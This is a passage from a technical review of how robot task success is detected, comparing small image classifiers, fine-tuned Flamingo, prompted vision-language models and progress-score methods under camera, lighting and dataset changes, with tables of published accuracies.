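Other groups kept a separate detector for each task but trained it on whole labelled episodes. For *RoboCat* (2023), a policy that performs many tasks, annotators marked only the moments when a task changed from unsolved to solved or back. Software then copied each mark to every later frame until the next mark. An episode in which a gear goes in and stays in therefore needs few marks, however long it is. The detectors were ResNet-18s (small image networks) and were about 90% accurate. The team used them to help reset the scene between attempts, but had people judge success for the published results because 90% accuracy wasn't good enough for that.

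Success is even harder to detect in tasks involving cloth. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a robot that folds socks. A hand-written check based on the sock's shape and area had false positive and false negative rates of around 20%. A classifier trained on 200 successful demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled robot attempts still had a validation error of about 15%.

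Researchers still correct detectors by retraining them on their own mistakes. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests robot policies without a person present, uses a detector only once its accuracy exceeds 95%. Training starts with about 1,000 labelled images per scene. If that isn't enough, the team runs the detector, collects the images it gets wrong and retrains it on them.

### From labelled videos to yes-or-no questions

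All of these detectors depend on the camera positions they were trained with. Du and colleagues, whose gear-handling robot and simulated household appeared earlier, ran the clearest controlled test of what happens when the camera moves. They fine-tuned Flamingo, DeepMind's 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and compared it with detectors that other teams had built and tuned for the same tasks.

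Flamingo's original training used eight-frame clips, so Du and colleagues cut each episode into stretches of 211 frames, about seven seconds, and kept one frame per second. Each clip comes with a question, such as whether the robot successfully inserted the medium gear. The answer, taken from the human marks, is "yes" if the gear goes in during the clip and stays in, or is in throughout, and "no" otherwise. If an operator seats the gear 12 seconds into a 28-second episode, the answers for the four clips are no, yes, yes and yes. When raters disagreed about an episode's outcome, the majority decided.

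Fine-tuning changed the vision layers and left the language layers frozen. One model learned all six gear tasks: inserting and removing a small, a medium and a large gear. The competing detectors were six ResNet-18 networks, one for each task, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on randomly altered images to make them more robust. Both kinds of detector learned from the same 101,789 demonstrations by human operators.

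As described earlier, an episode counts as a success only if its first clip shows failure and its last shows success. The ResNets apply this rule to the first and last frames instead of clips, with a threshold of 0.5. Using more frames did not make them more accurate.

### The moved camera and the extra objects

Du and colleagues tested both kinds of detector under three conditions, with no further training. In the first, nothing had changed since training. In the second, the images came from a camera at the back of the basket that holds the gears, instead of the front as in training. In the third, the images came from the front camera again, but the basket also contained two pegs and a board irrelevant to the task. The table gives balanced accuracies in per cent.

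| Task | ResNet, unchanged | ResNet, back camera | ResNet, extra objects | Flamingo, unchanged | Flamingo, back camera | Flamingo, extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Insert medium gear | 98.4 | 53.1 | 85.0 | 94.4 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| Insert large gear | 99.1 | 50.9 | 71.8 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| Remove small gear | 97.3 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 82.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
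| Remove medium gear | 98.7 | 53.8 | 93.8 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 83.6 |
| Remove large gear | 98.4 | 72.8 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 84.7 |

When test conditions matched training, the ResNets were better than Flamingo on every task, with an average error of 1.7% against 10.3%. Flamingo was particularly weak at judging removals, probably because the data contained five times as many insertions and a single model had to learn both an action and its reverse.

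With the back camera, the ResNets lost between 11 and 48 points, and on three tasks they did little better than chance. Flamingo lost less than 8 points on every task and scored higher than the ResNets on five of the six.

The ResNets that scored near 50% probably rejected almost every episode, though Du and colleagues published only the balanced accuracies. An episode counts as a success only if the network labels the first frame "failure" and the last frame "success". A network that no longer recognises anything and gives every frame the same label therefore rejects every episode, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. An engineer would notice this quite soon, because the robot would appear never to succeed.

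The pegs and the board lowered scores less. The ResNets lost between 4 and 27 points, and Flamingo lost at most 4.5. But the ResNets had started higher and still scored 8 to 11 points better on the removal tasks. Averaged over all six tasks, the two were nearly equal, at 87.6% and 88.8%. The small networks were still a reasonable choice for a laboratory that can fix its camera in place and keep the table fairly clear.

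This comparison is flawed because the test set for the unchanged condition includes all the training episodes and only 2,076 new ones. Part of the drop could therefore come from testing on unfamiliar episodes rather than from moving the camera.

Du and colleagues also tested how much data each kind of detector needs. They retrained both kinds on only 100 to 200 episodes per task and tested them on the same 50,000 to 60,000 episodes, nearly all of which were now unfamiliar. The ResNet for removing the medium gear reached 95.3%. The same type of network, trained on the full data, had reached only 53.8% with the back camera, so unfamiliar episodes alone can't explain the collapse. On five of the six tasks, a ResNet trained on 100 to 200 episodes from the camera used in testing beat one trained on the full data from the other camera. If the back view is about as easy to learn as the front one,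 someone who has moved a camera would do better to label a few hundred new episodes than to keep the old network.

With the small training set, Flamingo lost fewer points than the ResNets on five of the six tasks. For inserting the medium gear, it fell by 9 points and the ResNet by 28. The ResNets were still more accurate on all three removal tasks, though.

### Why pretraining helps with a new viewpoint

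From a fixed camera, a seated gear always covers the same patch of the image. A network trained to recognise just this gear from this camera can classify nearly every image correctly by checking the colour of that patch. If the camera moves to the back of the basket, the patch shows something else. Training on randomly altered images helps a little, but cropping or brightening a photograph taken from the front doesn't show what the gear looks like from behind.

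Flamingo was pretrained on a vast collection of images and text that shows objects from many sides and against many backgrounds. It may therefore have already had features that respond to a round object on a peg from many angles, so fine-tuning only had to connect them to the question about gears. Du and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis, and it is plausible.

Their experiment can't confirm it, because the two detectors differ in too many other ways. Flamingo is more than a hundred times larger, uses eight frames where the ResNet uses one, and was trained on six tasks together. The last difference may matter more than it seems, because a shortcut that works for only one task is less useful when the same network must judge five others involving the same basket. Training one ResNet on all six tasks, or training Flamingo's architecture from scratch, would have helped separate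 the causes.

Even with pretraining, Flamingo's balanced accuracy on the removal episodes was below 80% with the back camera. Without fine-tuning, it was no better than chance wherever Du and colleagues tested it.

### Unfamiliar tasks and everyday videos

In the simulated household, the shift is from known instructions to new ones. Agents controlled by various policies move through a house and follow requests that people typed. Flamingo and a specialised detector both learned from 546,887 episodes. The specialised detector takes the text of the request and 32 frames from the whole episode. Human raters score about 88% here.

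| Balanced accuracy | Specialised detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, new episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Neither detector had trouble when agents solved a known task in their own way, but both had trouble with new tasks. For instance, the training data included requests to arrange objects in an arc or a triangle, and the test asked for a square. The specialised detector had learned its vocabulary only from the training requests, so it could not interpret a new word. Flamingo's frozen language layers already contained the word, which raised its accuracy to 59%, 9 points above chance. On a test set of 272,031 clips that is certainly a real effect, but the accuracy is too low for the detector to be of much use.

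Du and colleagues also built a test from Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras while cooking, cleaning or gardening. Each short video has a description of an action and a mark at the moment an object starts to change, such as when dough begins to flatten. Clips that contain this moment count as successes. Clips that end before it count as failures, even though they often show the action beginning.

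Fine-tuned Flamingo reached 99% on the training clips and 62% on clips from new videos. Without fine-tuning it scored 50%, or 52% with four worked examples in the prompt. The 37-point gap between training clips and new videos shows how much of the training performance came from memorisation. The gear videos all show one basket, so a model that memorises it still does well on the next gear episode, whereas every new Ego4D video shows a different kitchen or garden.

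These results describe the models available at the time. In Chen's comparison of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general model, judged episodes from one low-cost arm with 93.3% balanced accuracy, using only four frames from each. The 2023 experiments are still useful for their design, which changes one thing at a time.

### Does the more accurate detector train a better policy?

In one experiment, Du and colleagues used Flamingo to sort the gear demonstrations into successes and failures. They then trained six policies to imitate only the successes, a method called filtered behaviour cloning. Over 20 trials each, the policies succeeded 55% to 75% of the time.

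For inserting the large gear, Du and colleagues also trained a policy on the demonstrations that the ResNet had classified as successful. In 100 trials each under harder starting conditions, the policy trained on Flamingo-filtered demonstrations succeeded 30% of the time and the one trained on ResNet-filtered demonstrations 33%. They take this as a first sign that the difference in detector accuracy (95.0% against 99.1%) mattered little, but the evidence is weak. With so few trials, the ResNet policy could really be 16 points better or 10 points worse. They also didn't train a policy on unfiltered demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering helped. And both detectors used the familiar front camera, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from demonstrations filtered by a ResNet whose camera had moved.

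### Moving between two robot datasets

In *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, Luo (2024; not the Luo behind HIL-SERL) studied what happens to a detector when the whole environment changes. The detector was MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, and the recordings came from two public collections. One, Bridge, contains 60,096 episodes from 24 environments, including kitchens, sinks and laundry machines. The other has 896 episodes of a UR5, an industrial arm, performing four tasks on one table.

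Luo labelled images automatically by their position in each demonstration. The last three counted as successes, and five random images from before the final stretch counted as failures. This saves labelling work, but every "failure" is an attempt that hasn't finished yet. Neither the training data nor the test set, which was built the same way, includes a cloth that the robot had pushed to the wrong place. The accuracies below therefore measure how well the detector tells finished attempts from unfinished ones, which is easier than telling success from failure.

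On that easier problem, the model needed very little training data. Before fine-tuning, it scored 49% on sweeping a cloth across the table and 56% on stacking cups, partly because it often failed to answer yes or no. After training on five episodes, or 40 images, it scored 92% and 94%. Ten episodes gave 86% and 91%, and twenty-five gave 95% and 97%. The dip at ten episodes gives a rough idea of how much scores on a 100-image test vary by chance.

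A detector fine-tuned on 400 Bridge episodes transferred poorly to the UR5. It scored 70.3% on unfamiliar Bridge tasks but only 52% on the UR5's cloth, where it wrongly approved 2% of the unfinished images and rejected 94% of the finished ones. Adding the 400 Bridge episodes to 25 UR5 episodes lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%.

Luo also altered the images and the wording separately. Eight paraphrases of the instruction lowered the score by 1 point, while ten changes to the images, including rotation, cropping, blur and brightness, lowered it by 20. On the altered images, the detector missed 51% of the successes but approved no failures. The results are pooled over the ten changes, so they don't show whether rotation did more harm than brightness.

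Detectors in new settings seem more likely to reject successes than to accept failures. The errors went in this direction in both of Luo's tests and probably did for the ResNets with the back camera. Chen also observed that his detector's probabilities ran too low in unfamiliar settings. This might be because successes resemble one another while failures vary widely, so an unfamiliar image looks more like a failure. But four observations on different detectors are too few to establish a general rule, and a policy in training can still find the failures that a detector accepts.

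### Newer tests of camera, lighting and background

The most detailed recent camera test measures progress instead of success. Robometer-4B, the reward model mentioned earlier, can estimate how much of a task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it separately for four simulated tasks, using cameras spread over a half circle around the table. They then tested it with cameras inside that half circle and others well outside it. The results table shows the average error of the progress estimate, so 0.10 means the estimate is off by a tenth of the task on average.

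| Task | Original model, inside | Original model, far outside | Fine-tuned, inside | Fine-tuned, far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| Push a cube | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.163 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.284 | 0.295 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Insert a peg from the side | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.112 |

For pushing and insertion, the unfamiliar angles roughly doubled the fine-tuned model's error. For picking and stacking they made no difference. Even where the error doubled, the fine-tuned model remained better than the original. This was much milder than the collapse of the ResNets in 2023, probably because the model had trained on many camera positions instead of one. The reported errors may be somewhat too low, because Tu and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep partly by its error on the outlying cameras. Narrowing the field of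 view, as zooming in does, hardly mattered for pushing and insertion.

Their own remedy is to add the camera's position to the model's input. Each image patch comes with six numbers that describe the line in space along which the camera sees it. In the cube-picking task with one camera, this reduced the error by 27% at familiar angles and by 14% at the far ones. The remedy therefore improves the model in general rather than helping especially with unfamiliar viewpoints, and it requires a calibrated camera.

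A second camera helped far more. When the model processed both views together, its error at the far angles was between 0.03 and 0.05 on all four tasks. The second camera always stood in the same familiar position, so this mainly supports keeping one camera where it was. From some angles, a cube resting on another cube looks the same as one standing behind it, and no amount of training can distinguish them without another viewpoint. Averaging the estimates from separate cameras is riskier. With the original Robometer, averaging the best camera with the worst lowered the correlation with true progress from 0.79 to 0.43.

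Two other groups have tried to reduce dependence on viewpoint through training. *MARVL* (2026) describes a test that switches the camera every five steps while a robot performs a task correctly. The reward from an unmodified vision-language model swung widely with each switch, but it stayed steady with a fine-tuned image encoder. *Guardian* (2025), a model that detects robot failures, was trained on simulated episodes with either one view or four, chosen at random, so that it wouldn't rely on any particular view.

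Lighting appears to be a smaller problem than viewpoint. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model checks simple facts about a scene for a robot planner. Its answers generally remained reliable when the lighting changed, except when heavy shadows fell on the objects in front of a two-armed robot. That test used only five arrangements of objects for each lighting condition.

The evidence is firmer for policies, which face a related problem. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six robot policies averaged 58% success in simulated episodes after the camera changed and 95% after the lighting changed. Its explanation is that new lighting changes only how objects look, while a new camera position changes where they appear in the image and how their position in the image relates to their position in the world. A policy needs this relation to steer the arm, but a success detector only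 has to recognise the result, so the gap could well be smaller for detectors.

In practice these changes occur together, because a different laboratory has its own camera positions, lights, tables and often robots. Fine-tuning on robot episodes did not improve accuracy under these combined changes in Chen's test. His detector had a balanced accuracy of 78.2% in unfamiliar laboratories and on unfamiliar robots, compared with 79.4% for the general model it was built from.

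## Asking a general vision-language model whether the task succeeded

A laboratory can prompt a general vision-language model to judge a robot the model has never seen, without collecting labelled episodes. In Chen's tests on unfamiliar laboratories, prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning. The result depends on the model, which frames the prompt includes, how it orders and labels them, how it describes the task, and how a program turns the model's output into a verdict.

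### Writing the prompt

Every frame costs money and takes up part of the context window, the limited amount of input the model can process at once. Chen sent at most about ten frames per episode. Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGVL*, a benchmark of how well models track a robot's progress, sent 15 so that models with small context windows could take part. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, sent 30. In a 30-second episode, ten evenly spaced frames are 3.3 seconds apart and thirty are about one second apart. A gripper can drop a cup and pick it up again in three seconds, so ten frames could miss a drop that the task forbids. If only the final scene matters, the last frame is the most important, preferably taken after the gripper has moved out of the way.

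Sometimes no single camera shows the whole result. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, gives the example of moving an orange pack of biscuits from a basket to the shelf next to a blue bowl. With several cameras, the prompt has to make clear which images show the same moment. If a wrist image follows a table image without a label, the change of viewpoint can look like a change in the scene.

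The instruction that the robot received is often too vague to judge by. Budzianowski and colleagues found public datasets with instructions such as "Dig grass and dump in dump truck", which leaves open how much grass is enough. Another asked the robot to move a vial to "another pocket" when there were several to choose from. A judge needs the success criterion as well as the instruction. For a peg insertion filmed by two cameras, a prompt might read:

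> These ten images show one attempt by a robot arm to put a peg into a hole. They are five pairs in time order, each with an image from the wrist camera followed by one from the camera beside the table. The attempt is a success only if the last pair shows the peg fully in the hole and the gripper open. A peg that leans on the rim or is only partway in is a failure. Describe where the peg is in the last pair. Then write one word on a new line: success or failure.

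In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge simulated robot videos, using a prompt that contained the task instruction but no success criterion. The models often accepted attempts in which the arm had almost placed the object, or had made the right sort of motion without finishing. They also accepted attempts with the wrong object, such as putting a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction asked for the Pepsi. A written criterion might prevent some of the near-miss errors, but probably not the mix-up of the cans, because the instruction already named the right one.

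A prompt can also contain solved examples. Saurabh and colleagues tried this, but the examples increased the input from about 7,000 tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and images) to 64,000, so the team left them out.

### A written yes or no

The simplest readout is the word the model writes. The user can ask for that word alone or for some reasoning as well. Reasoning, such as a description of the peg, can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model generates each token from the ones before it. Saurabh and colleagues instruct the model to write only the verdict, while Budzianowski and colleagues instruct it to describe each frame before scoring it. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the description.

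Reasoning also takes time. The benchmark in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* has an offline setting with no time limit and a real-time setting in which the accuracy score accounts for the delay. Saurabh and colleagues measured about seven seconds and $0.03 per video, even without written reasoning. At that rate, sorting 1,000 recorded episodes costs $30 and takes about two hours, or less time if requests run in parallel. But a policy that acts ten times a second would take about 70 more actions before the verdict arrived.

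Their test set has 1,032 videos of four tasks, produced by three robot policies in simulation, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each task. They published precision and recall (also called sensitivity). Because of the equal split, specificity can be calculated from these two numbers. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Task | GPT-4.1, sensitivity | GPT-4.1, specificity | GPT-4.1, balanced accuracy | Gemini-2.5-Flash, sensitivity | Gemini-2.5-Flash, specificity | Gemini-2.5-Flash, balanced accuracy |
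|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 25 | 95 | 60 | 73 | 43 | 58 |
| Pick up an object | 54 | 84 | 69 | 84 | 46 | 65 |
| Put an object in a container | 74 | 98 | 86 | 65 | 82 | 73 |
| Put an object on another | 75 | 97 | 86 | 87 | 58 | 72 |

Given the same prompt and videos, the two models made opposite errors. When the task was to move one object near another, GPT-4.1 rejected three quarters of the successes, while Gemini accepted more than half of the failures. That task may have been hard to judge partly because the prompt never defined "near". Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining the two models by a vote, but a vote between two models needs a rule for disagreements. Counting an episode as a success only if both models accept it would remove many of Gemini's false positives, but it would also reduce sensitivity below that of GPT-4.1 alone.

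These figures may understate what the judges would achieve on ordinary episodes. The team selected the successes so that clean, middling and clumsy ones were equally common, whereas more than half of the successful pick-ups in the original collection were clean. Both models were also about a year old when the paper appeared in May 2026. They still did much better than the four open models in a small pilot, all of which answered "Successful" for every video.

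### The probability of the answer

A written verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. If z1 is the logit for "yes" and z0 the logit for "no", the probability of success is

p = exp(z1/T) / (exp(z0/T) + exp(z1/T))

where T is the temperature. This is the formula for temperature scaling again, with both answers written out. Suppose z1 is 1.2 and z0 is 0.3. At T = 1, the two exponentials are 3.32 and 1.35, so p is 3.32/4.67, or 0.71. At T = 0.9, the value Chen fitted, p is 0.73.

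The formula uses only the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 3% and "no" 1%, p is 0.75, even though the other 96% went to words that would begin a longer reply. The formula also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Saurabh and colleagues used such probabilities to attach an uncertainty to each verdict. They report three measures:

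- The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the answer the model prefers, so it is high when the model is confident.
- Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when both are equally likely.
- DeepGini also rises with uncertainty in the results tables, although the paper's text describes it as the gap between the two highest probabilities, which would fall.

By all three measures, the judges were almost always confident. The maximum probability averaged between 0.979 and 0.994 for GPT-4.1, depending on the task, and at least 0.9999 for Gemini. Yet Gemini misjudged 42% of the videos in which the robot had to move one object near another. Repeating the evaluation didn't expose the errors, because both models' scores hardly changed over the ten runs.

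Low uncertainty would still be useful if confidence were slightly lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. To test this, the team gave each video an error score from 0 to 5, combining errors in the verdict and in the execution-quality grade. The rank correlation between this score and entropy was between 0.05 and 0.31 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1, it was about 0.2 on two tasks and almost zero on the other two.

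Temperature scaling can't fix this. Lowering a confidence of 0.9999 to 0.58 would require a T of nearly 30. It would also leave the videos in the same order from most to least certain, and that order gives little help in finding the mistakes. A laboratory that had people check only the uncertain verdicts would miss many of the wrong ones.

### Progress scores and shuffled frames

The remaining readout is a progress score, the model's estimate of what percentage of the task is complete. The user counts the episode as a success if the final score exceeds a threshold, say 95%. This works only if the model can tell a nearly finished task from a finished one.

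Asking for these percentages directly works badly. Ma and colleagues found that when a model receives the frames in order, it tends to return steadily rising percentages for every video, regardless of how well the robot does. They suspect that training on ordered video teaches models to use the order as a cue. Budzianowski and colleagues later saw the same behaviour in newer commercial models given ordered frames.

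Generative Value Learning (GVL), by Ma and colleagues, removes the cue by shuffling the frames. The prompt begins with the first frame of the episode, marked as 0% complete, followed by the sampled frames in random order. The model writes a percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers still in the context, which helps keep the scores consistent. A program then puts the scores back in the original order. The first frame has to stay in place because many robot videos look just as plausible backwards. Without it, shuffled frames of a robot putting a cup on a shelf could also show the robot taking it off.

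The prompt's wording also discourages the model from assuming that the robot is making progress. The version reproduced in *ROVER* (2025), a later method for reasoning about robot videos, tells the model that the robot's level of expertise is unknown and asks for a negative percentage if a frame shows less progress than the starting scene.

To measure how good the scores are, Ma and colleagues calculate their rank correlation with the true time order, which they call value-order correlation. It is 1 if the scores rise from each frame to the next, about 0 if they have no relation to time, and −1 if they always fall. For n frames without tied scores, the usual formula is

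rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by score. This is a sensible way to test a model on expert demonstrations, in which progress really should rise from start to finish. It is a weak test of whether an unknown attempt succeeded. Take two invented attempts at inserting a peg, with perfectly accurate progress scores for five frames each:

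| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the peg, tries again and succeeds | 0% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.9 |
| The robot moves steadily towards the hole but stops short | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.0 |

In the successful attempt, the second and third frames change places when sorted by score. Each is one rank out of place (d = 1), so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The failed attempt gets 1.0 because the correlation uses only the order of the scores, not their size. A threshold on the final score would have classified both attempts correctly.

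Some failures do lower the correlation. Ma and colleagues expect poor episodes to score low because such episodes often contain repeated attempts and many similar frames. That makes the measure useful for finding odd episodes in a large collection. In one public dataset of 150 episodes, Budzianowski and colleagues found a single episode whose progress rose and fell unlike the rest. They call a high correlation a necessary but not sufficient condition for good data. An episode can succeed without a high correlation, since a robot can recover from several mistakes and still finish the job.

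The scores also depend heavily on the model. On videos of a robot opening doors, Budzianowski and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.92 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.53 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On a more varied set of recordings from a Franka arm, the figures were 0.41 and 0.02. Solved examples in the prompt can raise scores substantially on unusual tasks. With two examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score rose from 0.05 to 0.66 on videos of human workers assembling electronics, and from 0.18 to 0.74 on videos of robot arms doing similar work.

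### TOPReward

Open models may do badly at GVL because they are poor at writing numbers, even if they can follow the video. *TOPReward* (February 2026) tests this idea by replacing the written percentage with a token probability. The prompt contains the video up to some moment, a statement that the robot completes the task, and a question about whether the statement is true. The progress score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next token is "True". Computing this score for longer and longer stretches of the video gives a progress curve.

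With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the average correlation with time rose from 0.32 under GVL to 0.94 on the team's own set of successful episodes. The frames are in their true order here, so the score might simply rise with the length of the video. To check, the team paired 150 successful episodes with instructions for other tasks. The average log-probability dropped from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a typical probability of about 19% to about 0.6%, so the score does depend on the instruction. But even with the right instruction, the typical probability was far below 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 would make no sense for this raw score.

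The method is also sensitive to formatting. The correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.945 to 0.500 when the team wrapped the same prompt in a chat template, the standard text that marks each speaker's turn. Google's interface to Gemini always adds such a template, which may be one reason Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse with this method than with GVL.

To detect success, the team added two quantities with equal weight. The first measures how much the evidence for completion grew during the episode. The team subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True", averaged this difference over the last three stretches of video, and subtracted its average over the first three. The second is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" in answer to a separate question about the whole video. Before adding the two, the team standardised each by subtracting its mean over all test episodes and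 dividing by its standard deviation.

They tested this score on 150 successful and 129 failed episodes from low-cost SO-100 and SO-101 arms:

| Method | What it uses as the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *TOPReward* with Qwen3-VL-32B | combined token probabilities | 0.965 |
| *TOPReward* with Qwen3-VL-8B | combined token probabilities | 0.939 |
| Robometer-4B | output trained on success labels | 0.930 |
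| GVL with Qwen3-VL-8B | rank correlation with time | 0.728 |

With this many episodes, an AUROC near 0.94 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the 8B model and Robometer are effectively tied. That is still a good result for a method that needs no training. GVL is clearly behind, but this test ran it on a small open model, the kind on which it works worst, and used rank correlation as its score instead of final progress.

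The makeup of the test set casts some doubt on all four numbers. The benchmark's collection of failed and mixed attempts contains only 156 episodes, so most of the 150 successes must come from elsewhere, probably from its separate set of 150 successful demonstrations on these arms. Only six tasks appear in both collections. If the successes did come from that set, most tasks in the test supplied mainly successes or mainly failures, and a method that simply scored some tasks higher than others could look better or worse as a result. Separating successes from failures at the same task may be harder. The team also chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes, so success labels influenced the design, if not any training.

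These figures don't give the accuracy at any threshold. Standardising makes the average score zero in any set of episodes, so a threshold of zero would label very roughly half of them as successes, whether the robot had succeeded in 5% or 95% of them. To judge one new episode, a user would need means and standard deviations from earlier episodes, and some labelled episodes to set the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's claims for Gemini Robotics-ER

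Google DeepMind markets the ability to judge task success as a feature of its Gemini Robotics-ER (embodied reasoning) models. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says the latest version is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with additional training data for embodied-reasoning tasks, so it isn't a purely general model. But customers use it like any other model, by sending it images or video and a prompt. Google DeepMind produced all the results below, using its own tests.

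*Gemini Robotics 1.5* claims that version 1.5 of the model is strong at detecting success, both offline and in real time, with one camera and with several, and that it significantly outperforms GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and its own predecessor.

The main claim about success detection in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) is that the model can understand several camera views together. Graesser and Xu show it combining views to decide when a blue pen is in a black pen holder. They report higher success-detection scores than for version 1.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, both with one camera and with several. However, the single-camera and multi-camera tests contain different examples, and Graesser and Xu warn against comparing them. The scores therefore can't show how much a second camera improves the model's judgments. Measuring that would require the model to judge the same episodes with and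 without the extra view.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, judges continuous video as well as still images. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say this lets it catch spills, slips and misalignments during an attempt, and that it detects success more accurately than the models they compared it with. Their text gives exact figures only for two related abilities. The model assigns frames to one of five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, where random guessing would score 20% if the levels were equally common. It identifies when a key event happens with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

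Neither figure is an accuracy for success detection, and the progress levels would be a poor substitute for a verdict. The highest level covers 80% to 100%, so a peg that is nearly in can get the same level as one that is fully seated. A sample prompt in Google's developer documentation, *Video understanding*, is better suited to the purpose. It instructs the model to return the time at which the task was successfully completed, or an empty value if it never was. A program can read the empty value as "failure" and any time as "success". The prompt doesn't specify what counts as completion, so a user would have to add a criterion. According to the model card, users should also not rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transportation.

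## Vision-language models fine-tuned as judges

Fine-tuning a vision-language model to judge robots requires both successful and failed episodes, and failures are scarce. Most of the training data in this field comes from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million robot episodes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) could give the top grade to every episode they took from it, because all of them were successful demonstrations. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *Position* that few laboratories collect failures on purpose, because robots work in real time and can damage themselves or their surroundings. They add that researchers usually filter out the failures that do occur, because they want policies to imitate experts.

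Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people score real robots' attempts from 0 to 100. One model was GPT-5 with the shuffled-frame method, and the other two had learned from robot data. Given two attempts at the same task, the models agreed with people about which was better 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would score 50%. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid and set it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models kept rising. Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of failure data. The lower agreement on tool use doesn't prove this by itself, because tool use is also harder to judge from video, but they found that adding videos of real failures to GPT-5's prompt improved its agreement with people.

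### Making failures out of successes

The easiest way to create a failure example is to pair a video of a success with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure example when paired with "clean the pot". The label is wrong if the video also satisfies the new instruction, such as "move the pepper". If the instruction is chosen at random, a detector can often reject the pair based only on which object the robot handled, in which case it learns little about attempts that nearly succeed.

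Cutting a successful video short to make a failure example keeps the right object and instruction, but operators often continue recording after the task is done, so a video without its last second may still show a success. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended. Chen points out that a shortened episode may also complete a shorter instruction. Even a correctly labelled clip shows only an unfinished attempt, which was the weakness of Luo's test on the two robot datasets.

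The third method perturbs a successful trajectory. *Guardian* does this both in a simulator and with real recordings from Bridge. A perturbation may be too small to make the robot fail, so someone has to check the outcome. This is easy in a simulator, but a real recording can't be rerun with a slightly different grasp. One substitute is to play part of the video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The labels are plausible, but the motion often isn't. A robot that loses its grip drops the cup, whereas the reversed video shows the robot lifting the cup off the shelf. Tian and colleagues argue that perturbed successes can't faithfully represent the failures of a policy reacting to its own mistakes.

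### Grades from 1 to 5

Lee and colleagues used the first two methods to build RoboReward, a dataset, a benchmark and two fine-tuned models. Their models grade the end of an episode on a five-point scale:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
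| 4 | Only one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | All requirements are met |

They chose grades over a yes-or-no verdict after an experiment in simulation. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict either success or progress, then used its output as the reward on three tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the true success signal, while those trained on predicted success did much worse. Using five grades instead of a continuous progress score reduced performance very little, and people can assign grades more consistently.

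To create examples with lower grades, the team generated new instructions for existing videos. GPT-5 mini first describes a successful video, sampled at one frame per second. It then plans four tasks that the robot's actions in the video would complete to different degrees. A small language model writes an instruction for each of the grades 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejects inconsistent sets. For the pepper video, "clean the pot on the stove" gets a 1, while an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. This is more demanding than random pairing because some of the new instructions nearly match the video. The team also cut videos at early, middle and late points and had GPT-5 mini check the grades for the resulting clips.

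The team also took real failures from RoboArena and converted their human scores to the same five grades. The training set contains 45,072 examples, and the test set has 2,831 whose instructions don't appear in training.

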